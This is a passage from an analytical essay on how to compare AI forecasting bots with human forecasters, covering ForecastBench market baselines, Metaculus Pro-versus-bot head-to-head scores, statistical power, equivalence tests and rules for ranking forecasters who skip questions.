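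The test is also slightly harsher than its description suggests. Dominus writes that the 442 entries did worse than the price "they were handed", but the calculation uses the price on the due date, ten days later than the price in the instructions. A forecaster who copied the earlier price would fall about 0.008 short of the zero line, and with enough questions that shortfall would be statistically significant. The table shows the two prices and the main results on one scale. All scores except those for the prices are adjusted for the difficulty of the questions the forecaster answered.

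| Forecast | Approximate Brier score | Difference from due-date price |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models, without a price | 0.235 | +0.158 |
| Baseline models, with the earlier price | 0.102 | +0.025 |
| Earlier price, copied exactly | 0.085 | +0.008 |
| Due-date price | 0.077 | 0 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.060 | −0.017 |
| Cassi AI's system | 0.055 | −0.022 |

On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries did no better than copying the earlier price would have, and 239 did no better than copying the due-date price. These counts don't account for chance, but they suggest that most entries fall short of the market by either measure.

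The results don't show how many entries copied market prices. Several anonymous entries in the top 30 had between 40% and 67% of their forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price, but about half of all market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Forecasters who independently consider an event nearly impossible will often give almost the same number.

### What an edge over the crowd would miss

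Paleka and colleagues propose that ambitious benchmarks measure how much a model improves on the human crowd's forecast. People on forecasting platforms can usually see the crowd forecast and try to beat it, so models could see it too. A model that copied it would score about zero, so researchers would no longer have to hide it. The scores would also be easier to interpret than a Brier score alone, because zero would mean that the model did as well as the crowd.

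However, Vaticinus Research points out that if everyone answers the same questions, the edge ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does. The crowd's score on each question is the same for every forecaster, so subtracting it shifts all the averages equally. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the market price scored better than all 130 model versions tested. The version with the best edge was a GPT-4o version that had been given the price, as had 14 of the top 15. One of the versions that copied the price most closely would therefore still have ranked first by edge, although its negative edge would have shown that it did worse than the market.

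An edge score can also miss useful information. Alur and colleagues' system had a negative edge of 0.015 on the 322 markets, yet it improved the blend. In a preprint, Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, measured this contribution by predicting outcomes from the price alone, then adding a forecaster's probability and recording how much the log score improved. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, the standard set of models improved the log score by about 0.001 on average. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09 in the single round with human data, and they kept their advantage when Vaticinus scored both groups on the same 56 questions.

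That gap may partly reflect fresher information. The preprint appears to use the earlier price as its reference. If so, superforecasters may have seen up to ten days of later news that many of the models couldn't look up. The near-zero result for models also doesn't contradict Alur and colleagues, whose system searched extensively. Outside teams' entries, many of which use search tools, contributed somewhat more than the standard models, but the difference depended heavily on one round.

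The size of a forecaster's lead also depends on the mix of questions. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models compete best with the market when the price is near 50% and worst when it is close to 0% or 100%. Dominus found the same pattern on ForecastBench, where the average entry's result against the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, twice the superforecasters' overall lead. The pattern was weaker among the strongest entries, and reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool barely changed their result.

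An edge score gives forecasters who can choose their questions a new reason to be selective. A person who answers only when the price looks wrong could get a large average edge from a few questions, while a model that has to answer everything would make most of its forecasts on questions where the price is already about right. Vaticinus Research therefore recommends measuring contributions beyond the price only on a fixed set of questions.

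## Asking both sides the same questions: Metaculus's professionals against bots

Metaculus gives a team of Pros and a team of bots the same questions, so neither side can pick the ones that suit it. The bots scored −0.26 in the newest season, summer 2026, a large improvement on the −20.03 that Wilson reports for a year earlier. To judge whether they have caught up with the Pros, we need to know what these scores measure and how much chance could have affected them.

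### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

The peer score measures how much better a forecast did than the other forecasts on the same question. If *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, and *g* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that everyone else gave to it, then

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln *g*)

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Its logarithm equals the average of their logarithms, so the peer score is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else, multiplied by 100.

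Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, and it happens. For the person who said 70%, the geometric mean of the other two forecasts is √(0.60 × 0.50) = 0.548, and the peer score is 100 × ln(0.70 / 0.548) = 24.5. The table shows all three people's scores for both outcomes.

| Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +24.5 | −39.9 |
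| 60% | +1.4 | +3.2 |
| 50% | −25.9 | +36.7 |

Each column adds up to zero. Metaculus explains that this is true for every question, because each score is an average difference from everyone else and the differences cancel. The person with the middle forecast gains a little whatever happens, which helps explain why crowd forecasts usually have positive peer scores.

The head-to-head score is the peer score with only two sides:

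head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the bots give 60% to an event and the Pros give it 70%, the bots score −15.4 if it happens and +28.8 if it doesn't. On numeric questions, the score uses the height of each side's probability curve at the actual number instead of a probability.

An average score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did, for example about 57% where the Pros gave 70%. With an average score of −0.26, the bots would give 69.8% in the same example.

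### What the subtraction removes

Subtracting one forecaster's log score from another's on the same question removes the part of the question's difficulty that skill can't change. If both forecasters know the exact probabilities, their head-to-head score is zero whether the question is a coin flip or a near-certainty.

The subtraction also removes much of the noise. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 78%. The first forecaster's log score, multiplied by 100, is 139 points higher if the event happens than if it doesn't. The head-to-head score differs by only 12 points between the two outcomes. If the two forecasters answered separate sets of such questions, we would need more than 200 times as many questions to measure the gap between them equally well.

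A peer score still depends on who else answered. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores 24.5 against forecasts of 50% and 60%, but −16.4 against forecasts of 80% and 85%. On the main Metaculus site, the crowd forecast has an average peer score of 14.8. The winning bot averaged 18.9 in the spring 2026 bot tournament, but it competed against other bots, so we can't conclude that it was better than the crowd.

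Rankings have the same weakness. Wilson's *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in an open tournament in summer 2025, in the top 7%. Only 51 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, but they included everyone who beat the bot, so it came 37th among them too. In spring 2026 a newer bot came 33rd of 1,130, and also 33rd among the 54 who answered most of the questions.

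Peer scores also don't remove selection by advantage. For example, suppose a nurse assigns 80% probability to the actual outcome on questions about hospital admissions and 60% on questions about interest rates. An economist does the reverse, and a model assigns 70% on every question, with equally many questions on each subject. If all three answer every question, the model has the best average peer score, at +1.0, and each person averages −0.5. If the nurse and the economist answer only questions on their own subjects, the model is always compared with a specialist and averages −13.4, even though nobody's skill has changed and the scores allow for difficulty in both cases.

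### How Metaculus assigns the questions

Metaculus deals with this problem by choosing the Pros' questions for them. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes how, in the spring season, Metaculus drew the Pros' questions each week at random from the upcoming bot questions, with some constraints to spread out the schedule. One of the 100 questions proved too ambiguous to resolve. Of the other 99, 63 were yes/no, 27 were numeric and nine were multiple-choice.

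The ten Pros had three days to answer each question. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period, and Metaculus scored the forecast each side had in place when the question closed. The bots could therefore use news at least as recent as the Pros', but they could not see the Pros' forecasts.

Seven Pros answered all 99 questions, and the other three missed six between them. Bots missed more, for reasons including outages and badly formatted answers. Preseen-Chestnut, a member of the bot team, answered only 71. When a member of either team missed a question, Metaculus combined the forecasts of the members who had answered it.

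For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus took the median probability for each option and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. For numeric questions, it averaged the members' probability curves.

Metaculus chose the ten bots by their total peer scores on questions that the Pros did not answer. The Pros had also qualified on questions outside the comparison, through their earlier records on the platform.

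One remaining difference is that the Pros could read one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, while the bots forecast separately and Metaculus combined their answers afterwards. Each Pro's forecast may therefore already have included some of what the other nine knew. This is another possible explanation for why the bots looked better as a team than as individuals, because pooling adds less when team members have already shared their information.

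The way forecasters enter their answers can also give one side an advantage. Airbus can only deliver a whole number of aircraft in a month, but Metaculus at first scored a question about its deliveries as if any decimal were possible. Bots submit probability curves through software, so they can put a sharp spike on every whole number and nothing in between, while people have to shape their curves by hand on a screen. The spikes raise a bot's score without making its forecast more informative, so Metaculus converts such questions to a format that scores whole numbers only.

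Random assignment supports conclusions only about the kind of question in the pool. Good Judgment objects that all of Metaculus's questions in these contests are short-term. In spring 2026, every question was due to resolve between January and May. A bot team that matches the Pros on such questions might do worse than they do on events several years away.

### Six seasons of results

The table shows the bot team's head-to-head score in each season with a Pro comparison. The summer interval is derived from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two sides were equally accurate. That p-value implies a gap of about 0.08 standard errors, so one standard error is about 3.2 points.

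| Season | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |

The Pros have scored higher than the bots in all six seasons, and their lead was statistically significant in three. The summer score is the closest to zero, but its interval is much wider than spring's, so it is weaker evidence that the gap is small.

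The bots' improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to explain by chance. The score rose by 18.8 points, with a margin of error of about 9. The change from spring to summer was one point, and Wilson finds it was not statistically significant.

Smaller changes between seasons have led to misleading headlines. Metaculus called its report on the last quarter of 2024 "Bots Are Closing The Gap" and the next one "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". The bots' score fell by 8.8 points between the two seasons, but the margin of error on that change was about 14 points.

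A head-to-head score also can't show which side has changed. In the 2024–25 seasons, one of Metaculus's own bots kept using GPT-4o with only minor changes. It fell from 4th of 55 bots to 82nd of 96, which suggests that its rivals were improving. Yet the best bots made no clear progress against the Pros over the same period. Metaculus suggested that the Pros were improving too, mainly by learning to work as a team. The Pros also had access to better AI research tools, so their forecasts may partly reflect help from AI.

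The kinds of question have also changed. The two 2024 seasons had only yes/no questions. In April–June 2025, the bots scored −14.8 on yes/no questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones. In spring 2026, they scored −2.51 on yes/no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice ones and +3.47 on numeric ones. These figures come from small samples, some very small. Still, the bots improved greatly on yes/no questions alone, so the new mix of questions can't explain the whole change.

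### Winning more questions

The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If the two teams were equally likely to win each question, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. But their average scores were nearly equal, because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins.

A less accurate forecaster can win most of the questions. Suppose many events each have a 64% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 64% every time, and another exaggerates and says 70%. The exaggerator wins by 9 points whenever an event happens, which is 64% of the time, but loses by 18 points whenever it doesn't, and so is 0.8 points behind on average. The share of questions won therefore doesn't measure accuracy in the way that a proper score does, though nothing suggests that the Pros were exaggerating. An evaluator who chose between the two measures after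 seeing the results could report either a significant Pro lead or no clear difference.

The spring ranking of individuals favoured the Pros more clearly, with nine of the ten above every bot. The ranking used total points, but Preseen-Chestnut would have come fifth by average score on the 71 questions it answered. The Pros had also seen one another's forecasts, so their nine results were not independent. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, so the bots narrowed the gap between individuals too, even though the team score hardly moved.

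### How many questions it takes to find a gap

The spring interval shows how noisy the comparison is. It extends 3.62 points on either side of −1.25. With 99 questions, a 95% interval extends about 1.98 standard errors each way, so the standard error is 3.62 / 1.98 = 1.82 points. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions divided by the square root of the number of questions. The standard deviation is therefore

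1.82 × √99 ≈ 18 points

A typical question moved the score by far more than the 1.25-point average, and rare surprises can move it further. If the bots give an event a 1% chance, the Pros give it 10%, and it happens, the bots score −230 on that question. Over 99 questions, that lowers their average by 2.3 points, nearly twice the spring gap.

An evaluator can use the standard deviation to plan a study. Suppose the aim is an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real gap exists. The gap then has to be 2.80 standard errors wide. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance at the usual 5% level, and another 0.84 ensure that the result gets there four times out of five. This gives

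number of questions = (2.80 × standard deviation / gap)²

A gap of 1.25 points requires about 1,650 questions. The table also gives the number of questions for other gaps, and for the larger standard deviation of about 42 points implied by the April–June 2025 interval.

| True gap | Questions needed, spring 2026 spread | Questions needed, April–June 2025 spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 26 | 140 |
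| 5 points | 100 | 550 |
| 2.5 points | 410 | 2,200 |
| 1.25 points | 1,650 | 8,800 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. Metaculus had easily enough questions in 2025 to detect a 20-point gap, but 99 are far too few to detect a gap of 1.25 points. If the Pros were ahead by that much in spring, a study of this size had only about a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. Not finding one is therefore little evidence against a small lead.

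Metaculus would need more than five years to collect 1,650 shared questions at about 100 a season and three seasons a year, and the bots would change greatly in the meantime. Giving the Pros more questions each season would help sooner. With 99 questions, the spring comparison could reliably detect gaps as small as about 5.1 points. If the Pros had answered all 297 scored questions, it could have detected gaps as small as about 2.9 points. But answering that many would triple the Pros' work, and they might spend less time on each question and forecast worse.

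The summer lead of 0.26 points is too small to confirm in practice, since doing so would take about 38,000 questions even with the smaller spring spread. Few users would care about such a small difference, so it makes more sense to ask whether the evidence rules out a gap large enough to matter.

### Testing for parity

An equivalence test answers that question. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. The evaluator can claim parity only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin, which rules out larger gaps in either direction. A small or noisy study widens the interval and makes parity harder to establish, whereas in an ordinary significance test it makes "no significant difference" easier to report.

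| Data | 95% interval | Inside ±5? | Inside ±3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | −4.87 to 2.37 | Yes | No |
| Summer 2026 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | No | No |
| Both seasons combined | about −4.1 to 2.1 | Yes | No |

The combined row averages the gap over the two seasons, weighting each by its precision, so spring counts for about three-quarters. The bots were not all the same in both seasons. Equivalence tests often use a slightly narrower 90% interval, but that would not change any of the answers in the table.

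Summer's score was closer to zero than spring's and its p-value was higher, yet summer fails at a margin that spring passes. A high p-value can come from a small gap or from noisy data, so it can't establish parity. Dominus notes that the Forecasting Research Institute reported a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system against superforecasters, and the same caution applies to that result.

The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could look at the spring interval and choose ±5 to announce parity or ±3 to deny it.

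The right margin depends on how people will use the forecasts. If the bots trailed by 5 points, they would typically give the actual outcome a probability of 66.6% where the Pros gave it 70%. If they trailed by 3 points, they would give it 67.9%. In spring, the best and worst of the ten Pros differed by 6.7 points on average, so a margin of ±5 would allow a gap between the bots and the Pros three-quarters as large as that. Some users could accept such a gap, but it is a loose standard for claiming that two groups are equally accurate.

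A margin also means little unless the evaluator fixes the set of questions along with it. Suppose Metaculus had added 99 spring questions with obvious answers, on which both teams gave identical forecasts. The score on each added question would have been zero. The bots' average would have moved to about −0.6 and the interval would have narrowed to about −2.4 to 1.2, which fits inside ±3. The evaluator could then declare parity by the stricter standard, even though neither side's forecasts on the original questions had changed.

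With the spring spread, an evaluator would need about 310 questions for an 80% chance of establishing parity within ±3 points if the two sides were equally accurate. If the bots were 1.25 points behind, the evaluator would need about 660, because the true gap would be closer to the 3-point limit.

### When questions share a cause

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Questions about the April petrol price and the April inflation rate are not, because a jump in the oil price would affect both. This matters for the comparison only if the head-to-head scores on the two questions move together. Both scores stay near zero if the two teams underestimate the jump equally, but if only the bots overreact to a headline about oil, that one mistake makes them lose on both questions.

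Bots may be especially prone to this, since many of them use the same models. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten best-placed outside developers who replied had all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model. Taking the median of ten bots removes errors that only a few of them make, but not errors that most of them share.

A standard approximation shows how much correlation can matter. If questions come in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between scores within a group, then

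effective number of questions = actual number / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Even a modest correlation between questions could overturn the spring result. If, hypothetically, the 99 spring questions formed groups of three with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would provide only as much evidence as 62 independent questions. The 95% interval would widen to about −5.8 to 3.3, and the result would fail the equivalence test even at ±5.

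According to Metaculus, tournaments give less weight to questions whose outcomes are highly correlated with others. In the spring season, Metaculus reduced the weight of some of the questions that only bots answered. When Wilson removed the weights as a check, the same ten bots still made the team. All the questions in the Pro comparison had full weight, so the interval for that comparison doesn't allow for any correlation among them. Random sampling makes the Pros' set less likely to include several questions about one event, but it can't rule this out.

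An evaluator can handle the problem by grouping questions that depend on the same event before any of them resolve. Resampling usually estimates uncertainty by drawing individual questions at random, with repeats, and measuring how much the average changes. Drawing whole groups instead keeps related questions together and gives a more accurate interval. When the budget is limited, it also helps to choose questions on new subjects, since a fourth question about oil prices may add little information.

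### The best of many bots

The more bots enter, the better the top one will look by luck. In spring, the 95% intervals for the ten leading bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of roughly 2.2 points. If 173 equally skilled bots had competed with independent errors of that size, the winner would have appeared about 6 points better than it was. Real bots differ in skill and share many errors, so the actual effect was probably smaller, but even half of it would exceed the gap between the bot and Pro teams.

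Metaculus chose its bot team on separate questions because a bot that was lucky in the qualifying round is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the Pros' questions. If Metaculus had instead chosen the top ten from the full tournament, which included the Pros' questions, Cassi AI's bot and jonahSingerbot would have replaced laertes and nostreambot. The two newcomers had the fourth- and sixth-highest total scores of any bots on the Pros' questions, while the two they would have replaced were outside the top ten. Metaculus would have picked the newcomers partly because they had done well on the questions used for the test.

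An evaluator who tries several team sizes can also pick a lucky result. Wilson tried many sizes in spring, and a team of four bots scored best. The differences among teams of two to ten were small enough to be noise, so reporting only the best size would have overstated how well bots do. Metaculus used ten bots in the main comparison, as it had in 2025.

Attempts to explain why some bots succeed face the same difficulty. *What AI forecasting strategy works best* tested whether 33 features of about 42 bots correlated with their scores. Four features were significant before correction for multiple comparisons, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none were significant afterward. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. A developer could test whether GPT-5.4 helps by running two bots on next season's questions that are identical except that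 only one uses that model.

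## Ranking forecasters who skipped questions

The Pros answered nearly every question that Metaculus assigned them. On an open platform, people skip many questions, so anyone who ranks them has to decide how to count a skipped question, and that decision can change who comes first.

### Averages, minimums and padding

When Metaculus redesigned its rankings, it first tried ordering users by their average peer score, which compares each forecast with the others on the same question. Metaculus reports that the top-ranked users had each answered fewer than five questions and had been extremely lucky.

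An average over only a few questions depends heavily on luck. The 95% interval for GreeneiBot2, the winner of the spring 2026 bot tournament, implies that its peer score had a standard deviation of roughly 32 points across questions. With that spread, an average over 288 questions has a standard error of 1.9 points, but an average over four questions has a standard error of 16. If 1,000 equally skilled people answered four questions each, the luckiest would average about 52 points above their true skill, while GreeneiBot2 won with an average of 18.9.

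Metaculus next ranked only users with at least 30 answers, and the winners had between 30 and 40. When it raised or lowered the minimum, most of the top places still went to people who had answered between one and 20 questions more than required. Luck can explain this too. With the same spread, the best of 200 equally skilled people would look about 16 points too good if each had 30 answers, compared with 5 points if each had 300. Metaculus also disliked excluding someone who fell one question short.

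Minimums are still common elsewhere. The Social Science Prediction Platform, where people forecast the results of research studies, requires at least ten numeric forecasts across at least five studies for one of its rankings. The five-study minimum stops people from qualifying on a single study, where one lucky guess about the topic might make all ten forecasts look good.

Metaculus settled on padding. If a user has answered fewer than 40 questions, it adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until there are 40. For someone with *n* answers, where *n* is below 40,

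ranking score = average peer score × *n* / 40

Four lucky answers averaging +100 now give a ranking score of 10, while 40 answers averaging +20 give 20. The average peer score on any question is zero, so padding with zeros amounts to assuming that people would have done about average on the questions they skipped. This helps weak forecasters, since ten answers averaging −40 give a score of −10.

Above 40 answers, the score is a plain average again, so a person who picks 40 questions carefully competes on equal terms with a bot that answers 400. Metaculus acknowledges that people who care only about this ranking may avoid some questions. For example, someone who averages +20 over 40 questions and expects +10 on the next one would expect answering it to lower their average to 19.8.

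Metaculus has considered letting users declare, before their first forecast on a question, whether the question will count towards their average. Users could then answer any question without risking their rank. But their averages would become even less useful for comparisons with models, because users would count only the questions on which they expected to do well.

### Totals

In its tournaments, Metaculus adds up peer scores instead of averaging them, and a skipped question adds zero. The person who expects +10 on one more question now gains by answering, because their total would rise from 800 to 810. Prizes are proportional to the square of the total, so doubling the total quadruples the prize. This gives people a strong reason to answer every question.

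Squaring the total could also tempt people to gamble, because the expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. GreeneiBot2's result supports this, since the variance of its total was only about 1% of the total squared. In a short tournament, a weak forecaster has more to gain from gambling, especially because a negative total carries no penalty.

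The main drawback of totals is that they reward volume. A forecaster who averages +12 on 60 questions gets 720 points and beats one who averages +20 on 30 questions and gets 600. The effect is stronger in Metaculus's Baseline Accuracy ranking, which adds up scores measured against chance. Chance is easy to beat, and the average score on a yes/no question was +13 as of November 2023. A user with that average on 500 questions would get about 6,500 points, while a much better one who averaged +30 on 200 questions would get 6,000. A bot that answers every question therefore has a large advantage.

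Dividing each total by the number of available questions makes it look like an average but doesn't change the ranking. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a similar participation-adjusted average for forecasters' accuracy over a season, counting skipped questions as average performances.

### Filling the gaps

Scoring a skipped question as zero has the same effect as filling in a forecast, and which forecast depends on the scoring scale. Metaculus's older tournaments compared each forecast with the crowd median, so a score of zero for the days before someone's first forecast had the same effect as entering the median for them.

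The median is hard to beat, so most people had negative scores and could have done better by staying silent. Metaculus found that this discouraged people from entering tournaments. The old rule partly made up for it by multiplying by coverage, in Metaculus's sense of how long a forecast was standing:

share of the prize pool ∝ e^score × coverage

Someone who copied the median on every question from the start would get e^0 × 1 = 1. Someone who beat it by a total of 0.5 but had only 50% coverage would get e^0.5 × 0.5 = 0.82, and so earn less than the copier. To make copying harder, Metaculus hid the crowd forecast during the first part of many questions.

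ForecastBench's original rule was generous in a similar way. Karger and colleagues treated a missing forecast as a model error. They filled it in with 50% on dataset questions and with the crowd forecast from the day forecasts were due on market questions. They conceded that some might find the market rule too generous, but they didn't want models to gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the market websites.

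On the market questions that Dominus later analysed, a model that left every answer blank would have scored about 0.077 under this rule, better than the 0.085 it would have scored by copying the older price in its instructions. The rule made no practical difference to the top models, which answered every question. By August 2026, according to Dominus, ForecastBench listed only models that had answered at least 95% of the questions, and it treated each missing answer as a forecast of 50%.

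A skipped question filled in with 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who knows an event's probability can expect to score at least that well by answering, so skipping never helps them on average. The penalty for skipping is largest on easy questions, where almost any sensible forecast would score much better than 0.25. The 95% requirement limits the total penalty. A model that averages 0.100 on the questions it answers and skips 5% of the full set would score 0.1075 overall.

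An evaluator should also treat missing forecasts the same way for people and models. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes SAGE, a system that combined human and machine forecasting. When the system submitted nothing on a question, the researchers scored it as if it had given every possible answer the same probability. When an individual forecaster started late, the researchers filled the missing days with the median score of the other forecasters. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but using both would distort a direct comparison, because the system would be scored as if it knew nothing while the person would get a typical forecaster's score.

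### The 20-question example under each rule

In the first version of the 20-question example, the model answers everything and the person answers eight easy questions and two hard ones. Suppose a crowd forecast scores 0.05 on each easy question and 0.20 on each hard one. The person skipped two easy questions and eight hard ones, so using the crowd's scores for those questions adds 2 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.20 = 1.70 to the person's total of 0.96. The person's new average is 2.66 / 20 = 0.133.

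| Rule | Person | Model | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of answered questions | 0.096 | 0.130 | Person |
| Average, at least 10 answers | 0.096 | 0.130 | Person |
| Average, at least 95% coverage | Not ranked | 0.130 | Model |
| Gaps filled with 50% | 0.173 | 0.130 | Model |
| Gaps filled with the crowd forecast | 0.133 | 0.130 | Model, narrowly |
| Person answers all 20 at their usual level | 0.150 | 0.130 | Model |

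The true gap is 0.020. Filling in 50% for the skipped questions widens it to 0.043, because that assumes the person knew nothing about them. Filling in the crowd forecast shrinks it to 0.003, because the crowd is better than the person. Both rules put the model first here, but with a slightly better crowd, the second rule would have put the person first. The crowd averages 0.125 over the 20 questions, so under that rule someone who answered nothing would get the same score and beat both the model and the person.

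### Bounds for the missing answers

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single fill by working out how much the missing answers could matter. The person's average on all the questions is

coverage × average on answered questions + (1 − coverage) × average on skipped questions

If the person had predicted every skipped outcome perfectly, their average on those questions would be zero and their overall average would be 0.5 × 0.096 = 0.048. If they had forecast 50% on every skipped question, their overall average would be 0.173. The model's 0.130 lies between these two values, so the scores alone don't show who is better. The person's overall average could also be higher than 0.173, because a confident wrong forecast can score more than 0.25.

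The model's 20 scores add up to 2.60 and the person's ten to 0.96, so to tie, the person would need to average 0.164 on the ten skipped questions. The model averaged 0.184 on those, so the person would have to beat it by an average of 0.020, after losing to it by the same margin on the questions they chose to answer. This is unlikely if people mostly skip questions that they expect to do badly on.

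High coverage can settle the ranking without any such argument. Suppose the person had answered nine easy questions and nine hard ones, with the same averages on each kind. The bounds would be 0.135 and 0.160, and the model would be ahead even if the person had predicted the remaining two outcomes perfectly. With these limits on the missing scores, the bounds are always 0.25 × (1 − coverage) apart, or 0.0125 at 95% coverage. They account only for the missing answers, so the evaluator still has to allow for chance in the answers people gave.

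Bounds are less useful for peer scores. A single yes/no question on Metaculus can score anywhere from −691 to +691, so bounds that assume these extremes for skipped questions would be too wide to be of almost any use. It still helps to calculate what scores on the skipped questions would produce a tie.

### Bots with high averages and few answers

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ranked bots by their total scores, which lowered the ranks of two bots that skipped many questions. futuresearch answered 51 of the 297 scored questions and came 41st, while winstonBot answered 137 and came 21st. According to Metaculus, both had average scores high enough for the top five.

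Metaculus's rule for its users' Peer Accuracy ranking would have kept both bots near the top, because each had answered more than 40 questions and so would have received no padding. Under ForecastBench's 95% requirement, neither would have been ranked. To reach even tenth place by total, futuresearch would have needed an average of about 74 points per question, whereas the tournament winner averaged 19.

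Metaculus explains that ranking by totals reduces the noise from bots that get lucky on a few questions. The noise is considerable. If futuresearch's scores varied as much as GreeneiBot2's, its 95% interval would extend about 9 points above and below its average. But a low total doesn't show that a bot is inaccurate, so 41st place is weak evidence of how well futuresearch forecasts. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, later reported that its bot was then first of 163 in the summer 2026 tournament. That makes luck a less convincing explanation for the spring average, though the company may have improved the bot between seasons.

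Preseen-Chestnut is a milder case. It came fifth with a total of 4,162 from 228 questions, although its average of 18.26 was slightly higher than that of the runner-up, Preseen-Atlas. If it had kept up that average on the 69 questions it missed, its total would have been 5,422, which is 20 points below GreeneiBot2's. This estimate is more reasonable for a bot than for a person, because a bot can miss questions through an outage, which doesn't depend on how well it would have forecast. Formatting errors are less random, since they may be more common on numeric questions than on yes/no ones.

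Someone who wants a best guess of each forecaster's skill can reduce each average according to how little evidence supports it. If the average forecaster scores zero, a standard estimate is

estimated skill = average score × *n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *k* is the variance of a forecaster's scores from question to question, divided by the variance of true skill between forecasters. Suppose the standard deviations are 32 and 10 points, which makes *k* about 10. An average from four questions then keeps 29% of its value, one from 51 questions keeps 84%, and one from 288 keeps 97%. This works like Metaculus's padding but has no cut-off at 40. It corrects for luck only, and assumes that the questions people answered are typical of the rest.

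### People and bots in the Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, Metaculus's own bots came 37th in summer 2025 and 33rd in spring 2026. Bots usually answer nearly all the questions, while people choose how many to answer. The table covers these two Cups and the fall 2025 Cup. For each, it shows how many of the entrants ranked below the leading Metaculus bot had answered at most 75% of the questions.

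| Cup | Overall place | Place among those who answered over 75% | Entrants below the bot | Of these, answered 75% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 | 514 | 500 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 | 516 | 497 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 | 1,097 | 1,076 |

In spring 2026, about 98% of the people the bot beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. Some of them may have been more accurate than the bot on the questions they answered, but a ranking by total score can't show this.

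The overall percentage can also improve while the bot's results get worse. Between fall 2025 and spring 2026, Metaculus's leading bot went from the top 4.3% to the top 2.9%, even though it dropped ten places. The number of entrants had more than doubled, but the number who answered over 75% of the questions rose only from 42 to 54. Most of the newcomers therefore ranked below the bot without giving it much competition.

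People who answer more than 75% of the questions, like the Good Judgment Project's most active participants, may be better forecasters than the typical user, so a bot that comes 33rd of 54 in this group could still be more accurate than most people on the platform.

Other bots have placed much higher. De Neufville reports that Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Cup. Mantic, a London company that builds forecasting systems, advertises on its home page, *The world's most accurate AI predictions*, that it placed fourth among 539 human forecasters in the fall 2025 Cup, ahead of six Pros. Mantic describes this as the top 1%.

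Accounting for coverage makes that result less striking, though still good. Everyone who finished above Metaculus's bot in that Cup, including the three people who beat Mantic, had answered more than 75% of the questions. Mantic would therefore also have come fourth among the 42 active entrants, in the top 10%.

The win over six Pros is harder to interpret, because Mantic doesn't state how many questions each of them answered. A Pro who answered half the questions could easily have a lower total than a less accurate bot that answered them all. Timing also matters, because Metaculus gives forecasters a score of zero for the time a question is open before their first forecast. A person who joins halfway through and averages +20 from then on gets +10 for the question, while a bot that averages +20 from the start gets +20. Mantic's page shows a Cup question on which its system made a new forecast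 every day, which few people would have time to do across a whole tournament.

In Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison with the Pros, which removed most of these differences, Mantic's bot answered all 99 questions and averaged 12.9 points. All ten Pros scored higher, averaging between 18.6 and 25.3. This makes it plausible that the six Pros lost to Mantic in the fall because they had skipped questions. The spring results don't prove it, because the Pros could read one another's forecasts and the questions came from a different season.

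## Letting the model choose too: accuracy against coverage

An evaluator who can't make people answer every question can let the model skip some too. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, defend this by pointing out that people in real forecasting competitions answer the questions they know or care about, and choose when to answer. The evaluator then has to measure how the model's accuracy changes as it answers fewer questions, and compare the model with people who answered a similar share.

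### Building the curve

Machine learning researchers call this selective prediction, and they plot a model's average error against its coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the standard construction. The evaluator ranks the questions by how ready the model is to answer them, for example by how far its forecast is from 50%. The first point on the curve is the score on the top-ranked question, the next is the average over the top two, and the last is the average over all of them. With *n* questions,

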